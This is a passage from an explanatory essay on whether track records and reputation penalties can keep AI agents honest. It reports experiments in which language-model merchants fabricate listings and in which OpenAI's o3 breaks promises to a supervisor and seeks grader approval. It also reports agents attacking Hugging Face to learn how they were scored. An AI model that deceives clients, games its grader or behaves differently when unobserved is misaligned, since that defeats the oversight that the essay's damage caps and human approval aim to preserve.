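or by nothing if the complaint rate is below 0.075. The platform chooses *c* to set the overall severity. Reputation also recovers a little each round. The threshold protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. They kept all their sales under CARP, but lost 11% of them when Yang and colleagues removed the threshold.

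The penalty rises with reputation because buyers are less suspicious of a trusted merchant. If two merchants mislead all their buyers, 46% of buyers complain about the one with a reputation of 0, but only 10% complain about the one with a reputation of 1. If the penalty were simply proportional to complaints, the trusted merchant would lose less than a quarter as much for the same lies. Under CARP, the merchant with a reputation of 0 loses 0.385*c* and the trusted one loses 4.6 × 0.025*c*, or 0.115*c*.

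The trusted merchant is still penalised only lightly in this example, because the threshold cancels most of its complaints. Without the steeper slope, it would lose only 0.025*c*. The figure of 3.6 comes from an assumption about how trust affects complaints, not from data on real buyers, so a platform would need to measure that effect itself.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues followed each fall in reputation with a short note telling the merchant that a recent change to its listing was hurting it and should be reversed. The note did not mention honesty. A version of the note that stayed in place for the rest of the run reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two commercial ones.

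Merchants whose lies lost them no sales never received the note and kept fabricating. Honesty therefore depended on lies reducing sales and did not last by itself. When the note appeared only in the round after a loss, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

The note may have influenced the merchants more than the lost sales did. Every group that received the note also lost sales, so the main experiment cannot separate the merchants' concern for sales from their obedience to the text. Yang and colleagues report that showing the note in every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. A platform that relies on penalties should therefore check that agents connect lost income with the behaviour that caused it.

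### When behaviour depends on the grader

CARP's merchants were honest when they stood to lose by lying. People who worry about AI safety raise a broader version of this problem. A record shows how an agent behaves when its work is scored. As long as the scorer rewards what the client wants, an agent that wants to help its client and one that only wants a high score will have the same record, no matter how many tasks are scored.

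In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model tries to please its grader by changing what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction each was taught the grader rewards, the more the model is trying to please the grader.

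The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
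|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

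Suppose the late version knows that an orchestrator is scoring it on honesty. It breaks 9% of its promises and earns a fairly good record. If it then moves to work where it believes only finished tasks count, it could break 87% of its promises, and its record, though accurate, would have given almost no warning.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and models released to the public also go through safety training. The experiment changed what the model thought the grader wanted, but did not test what the model does when it believes nobody is grading. Differences between the invented documents could have favoured one side, although they would not explain why the gap grew during training.

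Agents have also shown interest in their scorer outside such experiments. The evaluation group METR investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and found that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The objection matters most for agents that earn the right to work unchecked through a good record, because that record doesn't cover unchecked work. In an ensemble, an orchestrator can keep scoring every answer, so each agent does its next task under conditions similar to those in its record.

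### What a record still catches

Defenders of track records reply that most failures are not betrayals. An agent that cannot write a working patch when a test suite scores it will not write one when its work is unscored. If agents try their best under scoring, their recorded failure rate is roughly the lowest a client should expect. A poor record is then a sound reason to reject an agent, even if a good record is a weaker reason to trust one.

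Records also catch careless dishonesty, as Kerr and Cohen's random cheats show, and current models may often cheat carelessly. When Yang and colleagues told merchants to keep their complaints just below CARP's threshold, the merchants misjudged it and lost reputation, though they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant with perfect judgement could have misled only about 2% while staying below the threshold. A complaint-based record can therefore limit an agent that lies a little on every job and wants to stay in business, but it gives no such protection against a single large theft.

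The reply is weakest when one failure would be very costly. Suppose a failure costs $10,000 and reviewing a job costs $50. After 1,000 reviewed jobs without a failure, a client can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about 0.3%, or about $30 of expected damage per job. If the agent behaved the same way without reviews, they would cost more than they saved. But the record cannot rule out that the agent would betray the client on 1% of unreviewed jobs, which would raise the expected damage to $100 per job.

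Random checks close part of this gap by giving the client a record of the agent's ordinary work, provided the agent cannot tell which jobs will be checked. But checking one job in ten is a weak deterrent. The agent in the opening example would gain 29 more by cheating than by working honestly, and would lose its future income only one time in ten. It would stay honest only if it expected about 290 further tasks.

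### Capping the possible damage

A stronger reply is to limit what any agent can do, whatever its score. For example, a client might let agents work unchecked only if the worst possible result would cost less than $500. This protection does not depend on the agent's motives or on how it behaves when nobody scores it. A limit also makes honesty more attractive. If it lowers the most that the agent in the opening example could take by cheating from 30 to 5, the agent needs to expect only 5 future tasks, instead of 30, for honesty to be worthwhile.

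The cap has to stay fixed as the agent's record improves. Otherwise, an agent can work honestly until its cap is high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. Basic Trunits has this weakness because honest sales earn a seller the right to make larger ones. A seller with more trust units than its normal business needs can also cheat with the surplus without harming that business.

Even when each agent has a limit, the total damage can be very high. An owner with 40 names and a $500 limit on each could do $20,000 of damage, much as sellers in Kerr and Cohen's market used new accounts to get around Basic Trunits. Agents with different owners may also fail together if they run on the same model and it misbehaves in some situations. A thousand such agents could do $500,000 of damage within their individual limits. A platform therefore also needs limits for each owner and for each group of agents that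 run on the same model.

Some useful jobs exceed any reasonable cap. An agent that maintains a company's only customer database could destroy it or leak its contents. Backups reduce the damage from deletion, but nothing can undo a leak. For such work, the client can restrict the agent's access, have a person approve risky actions, or check each result before it takes effect, as MiniRep does with answers. These safeguards take time or money, but a good track record is not enough reason to drop them.
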